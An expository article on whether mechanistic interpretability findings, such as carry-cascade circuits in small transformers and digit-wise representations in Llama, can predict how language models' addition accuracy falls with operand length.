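# Predicting how accurately language models add and multiply, from the mechanisms found inside them

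## How a language model adds, and what would count as predicting its accuracy

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. They can add and multiply without a calculator, but not reliably. Their accuracy depends on the model and on how long the numbers are. In recent years researchers have studied the insides of some of these networks and partly worked out the steps that lead to an answer. Can someone who knows how a model adds predict how often it will be right on 50-digit numbers, or how much a larger model will improve?

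The question comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by how its parts work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting behaviour in new situations among the field's hoped-for uses. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes such predictions as a measure of progress, on the grounds that researchers rarely attempt them. It tested the idea on strings of parentheses. A model can score perfectly on familiar strings either by counting brackets or by checking how they nest, and only new strings can show which rule it uses. Addition suits this kind of test rather well because every problem has one right answer and it is always possible to write a longer problem.

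Accuracy also varies, so there is something to predict. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of the models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The one exception usually ran a short Python script. Bigger models generally did better. The decline was not smooth, and some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones.

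Those were mostly models of 2025. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested newer ones on 31 October 2026, with room to reason before answering and 20 sums per length. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every sum right up to 100 digits, and at 1,000 digits they got 19, 17 and 9 right, respectively. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model with 27 billion adjustable parameters, got 18 sums right at 10 digits and 8 at 100 digits. The 0.8-billion-parameter model in the same family got none right at any length. The accuracy curve is the share of right answers plotted against operand length (the number of digits in each number, L) or against model size. For the best models, it still falls as L grows, but at much greater lengths.

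### Tokens, heads and neurons

A language model receives text that a tokenizer has cut into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. The model predicts the next token, appends it to the text and runs again. It therefore writes a number from left to right, starting with the highest place value.

Inside a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each token has a list of numbers that successive layers revise. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is how the digits of the problem reach the position where the model produces the answer. A neuron in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) responds to a pattern in the numbers at one position and changes those numbers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that in small two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds digits in the same place, attention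 in the second layer determines which places need a carried one, and the last MLP adds it. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons that researchers have shown to carry out a given computation.

Tokenizers split numbers differently. GPT-3's tokenizer learned its tokens from the statistics of text, so 710 might get its own token while 711 did not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Most later tokenizers follow one of two rules. The first makes every digit a token. PaLM, the first two generations of Llama, and Mistral use this rule, as do the Qwen models according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). The second has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits long numbers into chunks of three. OpenAI has used it from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and Meta uses it in newer versions of Llama. Bie and colleagues infer from token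 counts that Claude Opus 4.1 also splits numbers into threes and that Gemini 2.5 uses single digits. A 50-digit number is 50 tokens under the first rule and 17 under the second (sixteen triples and a pair).

GPT models split numbers into three-digit chunks from the left. The tokenizer turns 8302080 + 3529456 into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, but the answer has one more digit and becomes 118|315|36, so its chunks cover different place values from those of the operands. Singh and Strouse added commas to the numbers so that the chunks started from the right. On sums of seven to nine digits, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Without the commas, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of the problems whose answer was longer than both operands, a drop that even a correct theory of how the model carries could fail to predict.

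It also matters whether the model answers at once or writes out its working. In a direct answer, everything that determines the first token has to happen in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If the model writes out the columns first, each carry becomes text that later passes can read, and the limits of one pass count for much less. Accounts of addition circuits mostly concern direct answers, so they do not carry over automatically to models that reason at length. Long working also fails in its own way: of the 99 problems that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong in Mohsenvand's comparison, which included multiplication, 93 were replies that ran out of their allowance of tokens. (A prompt that asks for just the answer restricts what a model prints. It does not necessarily switch off reasoning that happens before the printing.)

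### A sum whose first digit depends on its last column

Long addition, as taught in school, starts at the right. Take 147 + 255, an example from Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 + 2 | 4 + 5 | 7 + 5 |
| Column sum | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | none |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Answer digit | 4 | 0 | 2 |

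In 147 + 253 = 400, the units produce a carry. The tens digits sum to 9, so the carry continues into the hundreds and makes that digit 4 instead of 3. This is a cascading carry, one that passes through one or more columns whose digits sum to 9 and changes a digit further left. Lowering the last digit of the second number by one removes the carry, so 147 + 252 is 399 and the first digit of the answer drops from 4 to 3.

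Someone adding from the right knows each carry by the time it is needed. A model that writes single digits from the left has to write the 4 before it has written the tens or the units. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) sorts columns by whether they produce a carry. A pair such as 6 + 7 always does, a pair that sums to 8 or less never does, and a pair such as 5 + 4 does only if a carry arrives from the right. In the paper's example, 555 + 448 = 1003, the tens and hundreds are both uncertain, so the leading 1 depends on the units. A model that used only the next column, as Baeumel and colleagues argue several models do, would have to guess whether to write that 1.

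Writing the answer in reverse, units first, removes most of the difficulty. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains why. When a column's digits sum to 9, an answer digit of 0 means the column passed on a carry, and a 9 means it did not. The model can therefore work out each carry from the neighbouring column and never needs to trace a long run of columns.

Llama-3 uses three-digit tokens, so it produces 402 as one token instead of writing the 4 first. It still has to resolve the cascade of carries to pick the right token. In longer answers, it writes each chunk of digits before the next, so it must determine in advance whether the next chunk will produce a carry.

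### How often columns sum to 9

Two random digits make 100 equally likely pairs. In 45 of them, the digits sum to 10 or more, so the column produces a carry by itself. In 10 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0), they sum to 9, so the column produces a carry only if it receives one. In the other 45, the column cannot produce a carry. Diaconis and Fulman (2013), in *Combinatorics of balanced carries*, give the chance of a carry from two random digits in base b as 1/2 − 1/(2b), which is 0.45 in base 10.

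Carries from the right raise that figure a little. If c is the chance that a carry enters a column, the chance that one leaves it is

0.45 + 0.10c,

because only the columns that sum to 9 depend on what comes in. Starting from c = 0 at the units, this gives 0.45, 0.495, 0.4995 and so on towards one half. (The leading column is slightly different, since a number does not begin with 0: its digits sum to 9 in 8 cases out of 81 and to 10 or more in 45 out of 81.)

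A carry passes through a column only if that column sums to 9, which happens 10% of the time. It therefore has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting past two columns and a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past three. Long cascades are rare, but long numbers have many places where a short one can occur. A 50-digit sum has about five columns that sum to 9, and the chance that it has none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a model has to handle such columns in nearly every long problem.

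Baeumel and colleagues build on a finding by Levy and Geva that language models represent numbers digit by digit in base 10, whatever their tokens. If a model instead treated each three-digit chunk as a single large digit, the cascade would be a minor problem, because the uncertain case would be a pair of chunks that sums to 999, which happens once in a thousand. Given Levy and Geva's finding, that lower rate may not apply.

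Actual mistakes follow these statistics more closely in some models than in others. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. Singh and Strouse found no trend in GPT-3.5's accuracy with the number of carries. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy generally fell as operands got longer, but among problems of the same length it did not fall steadily as the longest chain of carries grew. So although the digit statistics are exact, predicting a model's accuracy from them also requires evidence about that model.

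### Scoring an answer

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers in which every digit is right. Per-digit accuracy is the share in which the digit at a given position is right. If a model answers 302 to 147 + 255, which is 402, the answer is wrong under exact match, but its tens and units digits are correct.

Per-digit accuracy and exact-match accuracy can differ widely on long numbers. If each digit of a 50-digit answer were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would be right 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or about 61%. Exact-match accuracy would fall to 50% at around 69 digits, the model's half-accuracy length. Cutting the error on each digit tenfold, to 0.1%, would increase that length about tenfold, to around 690 digits. A small improvement in a model can therefore look like a sudden new ability to someone who tests it at only one length.

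Real errors are not independent in this way, since shifting one operand can make almost every digit wrong. Per-digit accuracy helps show what went wrong. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, wrong answers usually differed from the right one in only a few digits, mostly the first two. A more lenient measure is teacher-forced accuracy, which *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) defines as how often the model predicts the next character correctly given the correct preceding characters. A model can score well on this measure and still fail when it has to continue from its own mistakes.

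Grading also varies in strictness. Bie and colleagues remove commas and accept a reply if any number in it is right, even if the model then settles on a different answer. Mohsenvand grades the last number in the requested box and counts a reply that runs out of tokens as wrong. Sample size matters too, because a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 questions right on a 20-question test about one time in twenty.

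### Forecasts and fits

Suppose a model scores 90% on 10-digit sums, and errors are independent and equally likely in every column. The model should then score 0.9⁵, or 59%, on 50-digit sums and 35% on 100-digit sums. If it does, how impressive is the prediction?

That depends on how the curve's parameters were set. A curve is a forecast if all its parameters come from evidence other than the accuracies it predicts, such as digit statistics and measurements inside the network, and a fit if they were chosen to match those accuracies. The example above falls in between, because its curve is calibrated on the accuracy at 10 digits and tested on the accuracies at other lengths. Bie and colleagues do something related with the errors they call close carries. They set one error rate from the share of wrong answers on a group of problems, then check it against the position of the first mistake in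 the answer, which they had not used to set the rate.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) starts from assumptions about errors inside the network and derives a formula in which accuracy holds up until the problem reaches a certain complexity and then drops quickly. Although the curve's shape comes from theory, the result is a fit rather than a forecast if its constants are estimated from the measured accuracies. A good fit would still be some evidence for the shape, because a curve with one adjustable number could easily fail to match the accuracies at a hundred lengths. But quite different mechanisms can produce the same shape. Missed carries and digit-copying errors would both cause a steady exponential decline if they occurred independently in each column, so a good fit to such a decline is weak evidence for either.

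Each account of how models add needs to cover three things: what researchers found inside the model, what accuracy curve follows from that finding and under which added assumptions, and what accuracy they measured, on which model and with what prompt. A network may not use a quantity found inside it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), exact-match accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers despite better internal access to numerical information. A circuit studied on three-digit sums can predict accuracy at 50 digits only if the same parts work the same way at that length. If the circuit comes from one model and the measurements from another, a mismatch between the predicted curve and the data may only show that the two models add differently.

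## Small transformers whose addition circuit is known

Predicting accuracy from a mechanism should be easiest in a network that only adds. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add pairs of numbers with up to five digits. Every digit is a token. Shorter numbers get leading zeros and the answer always has six digits, so each place value has a fixed position in the text. There are 10 billion such pairs and the network saw about 1.8 million of them, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

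### Three columns at a time

Quirke and Barez divide addition into sub-tasks. "Base add" gives the last digit of a column sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2. "Make carry 1" checks whether the two digits sum to 10 or more, and "make sum 9" checks whether they sum to exactly 9. Two more sub-tasks link the columns. One adds a carry from the column on the right, and the other passes a carry through a column that sums to 9.

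The network starts calculating at the equals sign and works out one answer digit per step, from the left. For the thousands digit, the steps are:

1. One head reads the thousands column and supplies its base sum, which has ten possible values.
2. Another head reads the hundreds column and supplies one of three results: the digits produce a carry, they sum to 9, or neither.
3. The remaining head reads the tens column and supplies one of two results, carry or no carry.
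4. The MLP adds one to the base sum if the hundreds produce a carry, or if the hundreds sum to 9 and the tens produce a carry.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, few enough for the MLP to store as a lookup table. At the next step each head moves one column to the right, and the same procedure gives the hundreds digit. The last two answer digits need only part of this procedure, because they have fewer columns to their right.

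Most of the evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling part of the network and seeing what breaks. When Quirke and Barez disabled all the heads at one step, usually only one answer digit went wrong. They also measured the loss, which rises as the network gives the right digit less probability. On questions without carries, disabling the base-add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The evidence for the lookup table is weaker, because Quirke and Barez inferred it from the size of the MLP and from what the heads supply, and did not test it directly. A second network, with different random starting values and a plus sign at the front of each answer, performed the same sub-tasks and had the same weakness.

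### A carry from three columns away

The circuit's weakness is that it computes each digit using at most the next two columns to the right. In 45 + 55 = 100, the hundreds digit depends on the tens, which sum to 9, and on the units, which produce a carry. The circuit can use both columns, so the network writes 1.

In 445 + 555 = 1000, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so the carry reaches the thousands. For the thousands digit, the heads read only the thousands, hundreds and tens. None of these columns produces a carry by itself, so the network writes 0 instead of 1. At the next step the heads can also read the units, and the remaining digits are correct. A network that followed the published pseudocode exactly would therefore answer 0000.

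The one-layer network cannot pass a carry from column to column, because its attention heads read the digits of the problem but not the results of calculations at other positions. It therefore computes each answer digit without reusing calculations made for the others.

Quirke and Barez predicted such a weak spot from the circuit and then confirmed it by experiment. Loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555. They did not turn this prediction into an error rate.

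### From the circuit to a failure rate

The rate takes only a little arithmetic. The circuit fails when two neighbouring columns sum to 9 and the column to their right produces a carry. With random digits, the chance of this at a given place is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0045, or 0.45%.

In a five-digit sum, the carry can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds, so the total is 3 × 0.45% = 1.35%. This is exact for five digits because no two of these cases can occur in the same sum. If they did, some column would have to sum both to 9 and to at least 10. Longer cascades are already counted because each contains the same three-column pattern at its right-hand end.

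For operands of L digits, the failure rate is roughly 0.45% × (L − 2). This slightly overestimates the rate for long numbers, because they can contain the pattern twice. The actual rate is about 3.6% at 10 digits and 5.7% at 15. If networks with this circuit existed at every length, their exact-match accuracy would be about 80% at 50 digits and would fall to 50% at around 155 digits.

The measurement to compare with this comes from a later paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), which they later renamed *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. Their one-layer, three-head network for five-digit addition got 12,621 sums wrong per million, or 1.26%.

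How impressive is the match? It helps to see what other limits on the circuit would have implied:

| The carry gets lost when it has to pass through | Derived failures at five digits |
|---|---|
| One or more columns that sum to 9 | 17.4% |
| Two or more | 1.35% |
| Three or more | 0.09% |

Each extra column of lookahead cuts the rate by a factor of more than ten, so 1.26% fits a lookahead of two columns and clearly doesn't fit one or three. The calculation is a forecast because it uses only numbers from the circuit and the digit statistics, but nobody published it before the failures were counted.

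The circuit implies 13,500 failures in a million random sums, give or take about 230 from chance, but the network failed 879 fewer times. That gap is too large to be luck, and it suggests that the network gets at least one in fifteen of these cascades right. The comparison also assumes that the test sums were random. If the test contained extra cascades, as the training data did, the circuit would imply a higher failure rate and the agreement would be partly a coincidence.

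The first two answer digits are a more serious complication. The network has spare attention at the equals sign, and Quirke and Barez suspect that it uses a better method for those digits, but they did not work out what the method is. If it resolved every cascade into those digits, only the failures in the thousands digit would remain, or 0.45%. Either the method rarely helps with long cascades, or most of the 12,621 failures have some other cause. Sorting the failures by cascade and by answer digit would show which explanation is right.

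The losses reported in 2023 can't settle this, because they may come from only 64 sums. At first sight they suggest the opposite. The tens digit had the highest final loss, 0.046, although the circuit can take account of every column that affects it. The first two digits, where long cascades should cause errors, had losses below 0.001. But each training step used 64 sums, and if the final losses come from one such batch, there is about a three in four chance that it contained no cascade that would make the circuit get a given answer digit wrong (somewhat less with the extra cascades in the training data).

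Comparing losses across lengths is no better. The losses were 0.009 at 5 digits, 0.011 at 10 and 0.031 at 15. If cascades were the only source of error and each failed digit added the same amount to the loss, the average loss per digit should rise by about 45% from 5 digits to 10, and by about 60% from 5 to 15. The measured loss rose by 22% from 5 digits to 10, and more than tripled from 5 to 15. Longer sums also take longer to learn, and all three networks trained for the same number of steps, so the loss at 15 digits may mostly reflect unfinished training.

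One other measurement comes from a Hugging Face model card, melephant's *Fixed-width addition transformer*, which reports 99.32% exact-match accuracy for a one-layer network on four-digit sums. The same derivation gives 99.10%, which is close, and the network again does slightly better than the circuit implies. This agreement is only suggestive, because that network's circuit has not been decoded.

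### What a second layer adds

Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to improve the one-layer network. Training on more cascades made it learn faster but did not lower the loss. Using four or five heads didn't help, and neither did adding a token before the answer to give the network another step to calculate in. A two-layer network with two heads per layer also failed. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each, and it made no mistakes in a million sums.

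The most informative of these results is that the extra cascades did not help. They should have helped if the network had seen too few examples, so it seems that one layer of this size cannot carry out the whole calculation.

With a second layer, heads can read results the first layer computed at other positions. The network uses this to resolve the carry cascade before it outputs any digits. It classifies each column as a certain carry, a possible carry (a sum of 9) or no carry, then combines neighbouring columns to determine whether each possible carry occurs.

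In 445 + 555, the units sum to 10, so a carry is certain. The tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so a carry from either is possible but depends on a carry from the column to its right. Combining the units with the tens makes the carry from the tens certain, and combining that result with the hundreds makes the carry from the hundreds certain too, so the first digit of the answer is 1.

The one-layer network does no useful computation until the equals sign, but the two-layer network starts while it is still reading the second number, classifying the hundreds and then the tens as their digits arrive. When it reaches the units, it combines them with the tens, and at the equals sign it brings in the remaining columns. It then writes the later digits from left to right much as before, using the base sum of each column and the carries it has stored.

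Quirke and colleagues reached this description on their third attempt. Their second hypothesis was a neater algorithm that worked out every answer digit at the equals sign, but experiments ruled it out. To test the final version, they disabled parts of the network and checked whether the outputs of individual heads fell into three clusters, one for each class of column. They also copied a head's activity from one sum into another to see whether the answer changed as expected. The results agreed with the description, though they again partly inferred what the MLPs do. An automated search then found the same sub-tasks in all seven of the two-layer networks they first studied, which added numbers of 5, 6 or 10 digits.

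This algorithm is complete, so a network that has learned it properly for a given length should make no errors at that length. The table compares the two-layer networks' reported failures with those expected from the one-layer circuit.

| Operand length | Failures per million derived for the one-layer circuit | Failures per million reported for a two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13,500 | 0 |
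| 10 | 35,700 | 0 |
| 13 | 48,800 | 1 |
| 14 | 53,100 | 199 |
| 15 | 57,400 | 10 |

Almost all the failures disappear. Quirke and colleagues claim accuracy above 99.999% on numbers of up to 13 digits, and most of their two-layer networks also meet a stricter standard of at most one mistake in a million. The few remaining mistakes don't rise steadily with length. The 15-digit network had more training than the 14-digit one and different random starting values, so the 14-digit network's 199 failures probably reflect its particular training run more than the difficulty of 14-digit addition. The circuit gives no way to predict that number. Errors are easier to predict from an algorithm with a known gap than from a complete one that a network has learned imperfectly.

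### Testing the rare cascades

Random sums are a poor test of long carry cascades. In a million five-digit sums, about 45 have a carry that starts in the units and passes through all four other columns. In a million ten-digit sums, the expected number with a carry that passes through seven or more columns is about 0.14, so a network that fails on all such sums could still get a perfect score.

Quirke and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of test questions by hand to cover the known edge cases and kept it out of the training data. The earlier study had done something similar with more than 100 questions, including 123 + 877 and 81818 + 18182. The decoded algorithm shows which cases to write. For very long cascades, the evidence that the network is reliable comes from these tests and the circuit, and hardly at all from the score per million.

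Long carry cascades are rare in random sums, so they have little effect on accuracy there. Whether a network can handle two neighbouring columns that each sum to 9 affects its accuracy curve far more than whether it can handle eight. But a network that fails on long cascades can still get sums like 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong, even if it scores well on random ones.

### One network for each length

Each row of the table describes a different network, so the table doesn't show how one network's accuracy changes with the length of the numbers. In a network trained on five-digit sums, the heads find the hundreds digit of the second number by attending to the ninth token. In a six-digit sum the digits are in other positions, and the five-digit circuit has no mechanism for redirecting its heads to them. The results show that a small transformer can learn a reliable algorithm for each of these lengths,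 but not what happens when a network is given longer numbers than it was trained on, which is the case we would most like to predict.

Kruthoff trained small networks on three-digit sums and found that they applied carrying to longer sums only if the training also included a few longer examples. In his three-layer networks, the heads of the second and third layers seemed to place carries jointly, and disabling any one of them had no significant effect. More layers can therefore make a circuit harder to trace even when the network still carries correctly.

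Adding a second task also changes the circuit. Quirke and colleagues copied a trained addition network into a larger one and trained the result mostly on subtraction, which needs borrows that can cascade in the same way. Of the 48 copied parts in one such network, 42 still helped with addition, but most of them now served subtraction too. When the researchers kept resetting the copied parts to their original values during training, accuracy got worse. In one case the network failed on 3,120 subtractions per million. (Quirke and Barez had proposed starting from an addition circuit in the same way to train a network on multiplication.)

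Results on subtraction also show that two layers are not always enough in practice. A two-layer network trained only on subtraction made no mistakes in a million six-digit problems but 6,672 in a million ten-digit problems. A three-layer network that learned addition and subtraction from scratch made 295 mistakes per million on ten-digit subtraction and 2 on addition. Another three-layer network, which started from a trained addition circuit, made 7 on subtraction and 6 on addition.

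A general language model has many more layers than any of these networks, so it is deep enough to resolve a long cascade of carries. But it learns addition along with everything else, from text that contains numbers of all lengths and has no extra examples of cascades added. Baeumel and colleagues found a lookahead of only one column in several such models, less than in the one-layer network.

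## Separate circuits for each digit

In the small networks, every digit was a token in a fixed position, so column-by-column addition was a natural method to learn. Llama 3 instead has a single token for 347, and the token doesn't show that the number contains a 3, a 4 and a 7. Several studies nevertheless find that general language models store the digits of a number separately and compute the digits of a sum separately. This suggests a very simple accuracy curve, although inferring the curve from the circuits requires some care.

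### Reading the digits of a number

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started by looking at the mistakes models make. The answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100.

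They then trained probes, which are simple models that estimate a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Each probe represented the values of one digit as points on a circle, with digit t at an angle of 2πt/10, and estimated the angle from the activity at the number's last token. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

The base-10 probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third onward. In the best layer they reached 96% and 100%. Probes for digits in other bases were mostly below 20%, apart from base 5 (67% and 72%), and a probe for the whole number almost never worked. Llama therefore stores separate digits even though its tokenizer doesn't separate them.

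A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also changed the digits. While Llama processed a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they turned one digit halfway round its circle. Turning the tens digit, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units, and about half of its answers came close. Replacing the number's token at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The circles affect the answer but don't fully control it, perhaps because the model also stores the number in other ways.

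### Swapping one digit of the answer

Storing digits separately doesn't require calculating them separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that work on only one column. They gave each model 1,000 three-digit sums without carries and grouped the sums by the two digits in a given column, so that all sums with 7 + 1 in the units formed one group. For each MLP neuron they then computed a Fisher score:

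F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of sums in group c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity in that group, and μ is its overall mean. A neuron with a high score for the units responds to the units digits and varies little with anything else. The neurons that score above a threshold for a digit make up its circuit. In the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, about 60% of MLP neurons belonged to one of these circuits. The circuits for different digits were largely distinct.

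The researchers tested the circuits by copying a circuit's activity from one sum into another. For example, two of the sums could be 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. Copying the units circuit's activity from the second sum into the first should turn 579 into 575, and copying the hundreds circuit's activity should turn it into 679. The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which the answer changed to exactly the intended number.

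| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These pairs differed only in the second number, but pairs with different first numbers gave similar results. The researchers report each circuit's results at the best of seven thresholds, so the rates are probably a little high.

The hundreds swap in Llama 3 8B was fairly clean. It raised the probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, and no other mixture of the two answers' digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. The units swap was less clean. The intended answer gained 31 points, but the answer with both the units and the tens from the second sum gained 11, and about 30 points went to numbers that matched no mixture. The digits in this model are therefore separable, but not perfectly. The low rates for the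 70B model could mean that its digits are less separate, or only that the selection missed more of the relevant neurons.

Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, and its circuits look different. Just before it writes the hundreds digit, the hundreds circuit takes up 70–90% of the MLP neurons in each layer. A tens circuit appears in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks, and there is no units circuit. This fits the one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues describe in *The Lookahead Limitation*, since the model could use the tens digits to predict whether there will be a carry.

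### Where the carry comes from

Those swaps avoided carries, so the researchers also tested Llama 3 8B on a swap that involved one. The first sum was 347 + 231 = 578 and the second was 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add to 12. Copying the units circuit from the second sum into the first would turn 578 into 582 if the circuit supplied the carry as well as the digit, or into 572 if it supplied only the digit. The probability of 572 rose most, and that of 582 rose much less. Copying the tens circuit from 347 + 482 = 829 likewise favoured 528 over 628.

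Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries. The swap leaves the original units digits, 7 and 1, available to the rest of the network, so a mechanism that computes the carry directly from those digits would still produce no carry. But the test is evidence against a tens circuit that uses the result of the units circuit, as a person does when adding on paper.

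Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used probes to find when each kind of information becomes readable in the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

1. The layout of the sum, such as whether the larger number comes first, becomes readable in the early to middle layers.
2. Carries become readable from about layer 14 and are nearly always readable by layer 19. The approximate size of the answer appears at about the same depth.
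3. The separate digits of the answer reach a high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28.
4. The correct first token becomes the model's top choice somewhere between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29.

The carry probes peak at about layer 18 for the units, 19 for the tens and 19 to 20 for the hundreds. This could be weak evidence that carries move leftwards through the layers, but the differences are small, and Yan notes that probes alone can't show what information the model uses.

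The division by digit may also be only part of the picture. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help with addition across several tasks, including finding the month six months after August. The neurons form groups that compute the remainder of the sum after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the research company's article on this work, gives the example of 6 + 8, for which those remainders are 0, 4 and 4. All three concern the units digit. The model also represents numbers on a circle of 100, which combines tens and units, so an error there could affect both digits. (To show that the model uses the circles, the researchers enlarged them to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls the evidence incomplete.)

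### From separate digits to a curve

Suppose that each digit of an answer is right with probability p, whatever happens to the other digits. Exact-match accuracy on L-digit numbers is then

A(L) = p^L.

| Per-digit accuracy p | 10 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

About 60% of random sums have one more digit than the operands, but including it would lower these figures by less than 1%.

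The formula assumes that errors are independent and that p is the same in every column and at every length. The circuits support only part of this, by showing that the units, tens or hundreds digit of an answer can go wrong alone, at least within a three-digit number. They don't give the value of p. The success rates of the swaps measure how well the researchers could control a digit rather than how often the model gets one wrong.

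Ordinary test scores constrain p a little. Llama 3 8B got all 1,000 of the carry-free sums right, which is 3,000 digits without a mistake, so its error rate on such digits is probably below 0.1%. The model would get at least 95% of 50-digit sums right if this also held for longer sums with carries, but the circuits are not evidence that it would. A 50-digit number takes up 17 tokens in Llama, and nobody has shown that the same three circuits handle every token. Even if they did, the model would still have to select the right digits as inputs, which could get harder as the numbers get longer.

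### Digits that fail together

Exact-match accuracy can vary widely for the same p, depending on how often errors fall in the same answer. If each digit is wrong 1% of the time, accuracy on 50-digit answers can range from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same answer, to 99%, if all the digits are always wrong together. It is 60.5% if the errors are independent.

If a model's only fault were that its attention shifted one of the numbers by a place in 1% of problems, about nine in ten digits of those answers would be wrong, and the average error rate per digit would be 0.9%. The product curve would predict 64% accuracy at 50 digits and 40% at 100, but the model's actual accuracy would be about 99% at both lengths.

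Carries link digits much more weakly. A lost carry makes one digit wrong, and it makes a second digit wrong only when the digits in the next column sum to 9, so it causes about 1.1 wrong digits on average. For example, in 147 + 253 = 400, a model that loses the carry from the units would write 390, with two wrong digits, because the tens digits 4 and 5 sum to 9. If lost carries were the only source of error and occurred at a constant rate, the product curve would still be a good approximation.

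Real models show both patterns. Levy and Geva found that about 80% of Llama's wrong answers to sums of four to eight numbers had only one wrong digit. Llama solves about half of the sums of seven two-digit numbers. If its three answer digits failed independently and equally often, p would be about 0.79, and 78% of the wrong answers would have exactly one wrong digit, which is very close to the measured share. However, independence implies a higher share on easier sums, about 97% if the model solved 90% of them. If the share stays near 80% as the sums get easier, some digits must be failing together.

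*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives more direct evidence against independence. The last digit of an answer doesn't depend on the earlier answer digits, but the models tested got it right more often when given correct earlier digits than when given wrong ones. An early mistake can therefore make a later one more likely.

The value of p can also differ between positions. Singh and Strouse examined wrong answers to sums whose correct answer was longer than both operands, and found that the first three digits were always right and the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token, was always wrong. A single weak position like this lowers accuracy by the same factor at every length, so it wouldn't make accuracy fall as the numbers get longer.

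Arbuzov (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, makes a similar point about long outputs in general. If errors matter only at a few tokens, accuracy can fall much more slowly than p^L, or stop falling once the number of such tokens stops growing. I doubt that addition avoids exponential decay this way, because the number of columns that sum to 9 grows in proportion to length.

### The product curve against measured accuracy

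The simplest test is to set p from the accuracy at one length and predict the accuracy at longer ones. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) gives addition results for models that calculate at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. *Number Cookbook* (2024) tested GPT-4o, without written working or tools, on ranges of lengths, so the calculation below uses the middle of each range.

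| Model | Accuracy used to set p | Length predicted | Product curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit model | 99.4% at 8 digits | 32 digits | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| 16-bit model | 99.0% at 8 digits | 24 digits | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| 16-bit model | 99.0% at 8 digits | 32 digits | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o | about 80% at 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits | 67% | about 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 80% at 5–8 digits | 15–20 digits | 55% | about 15% |

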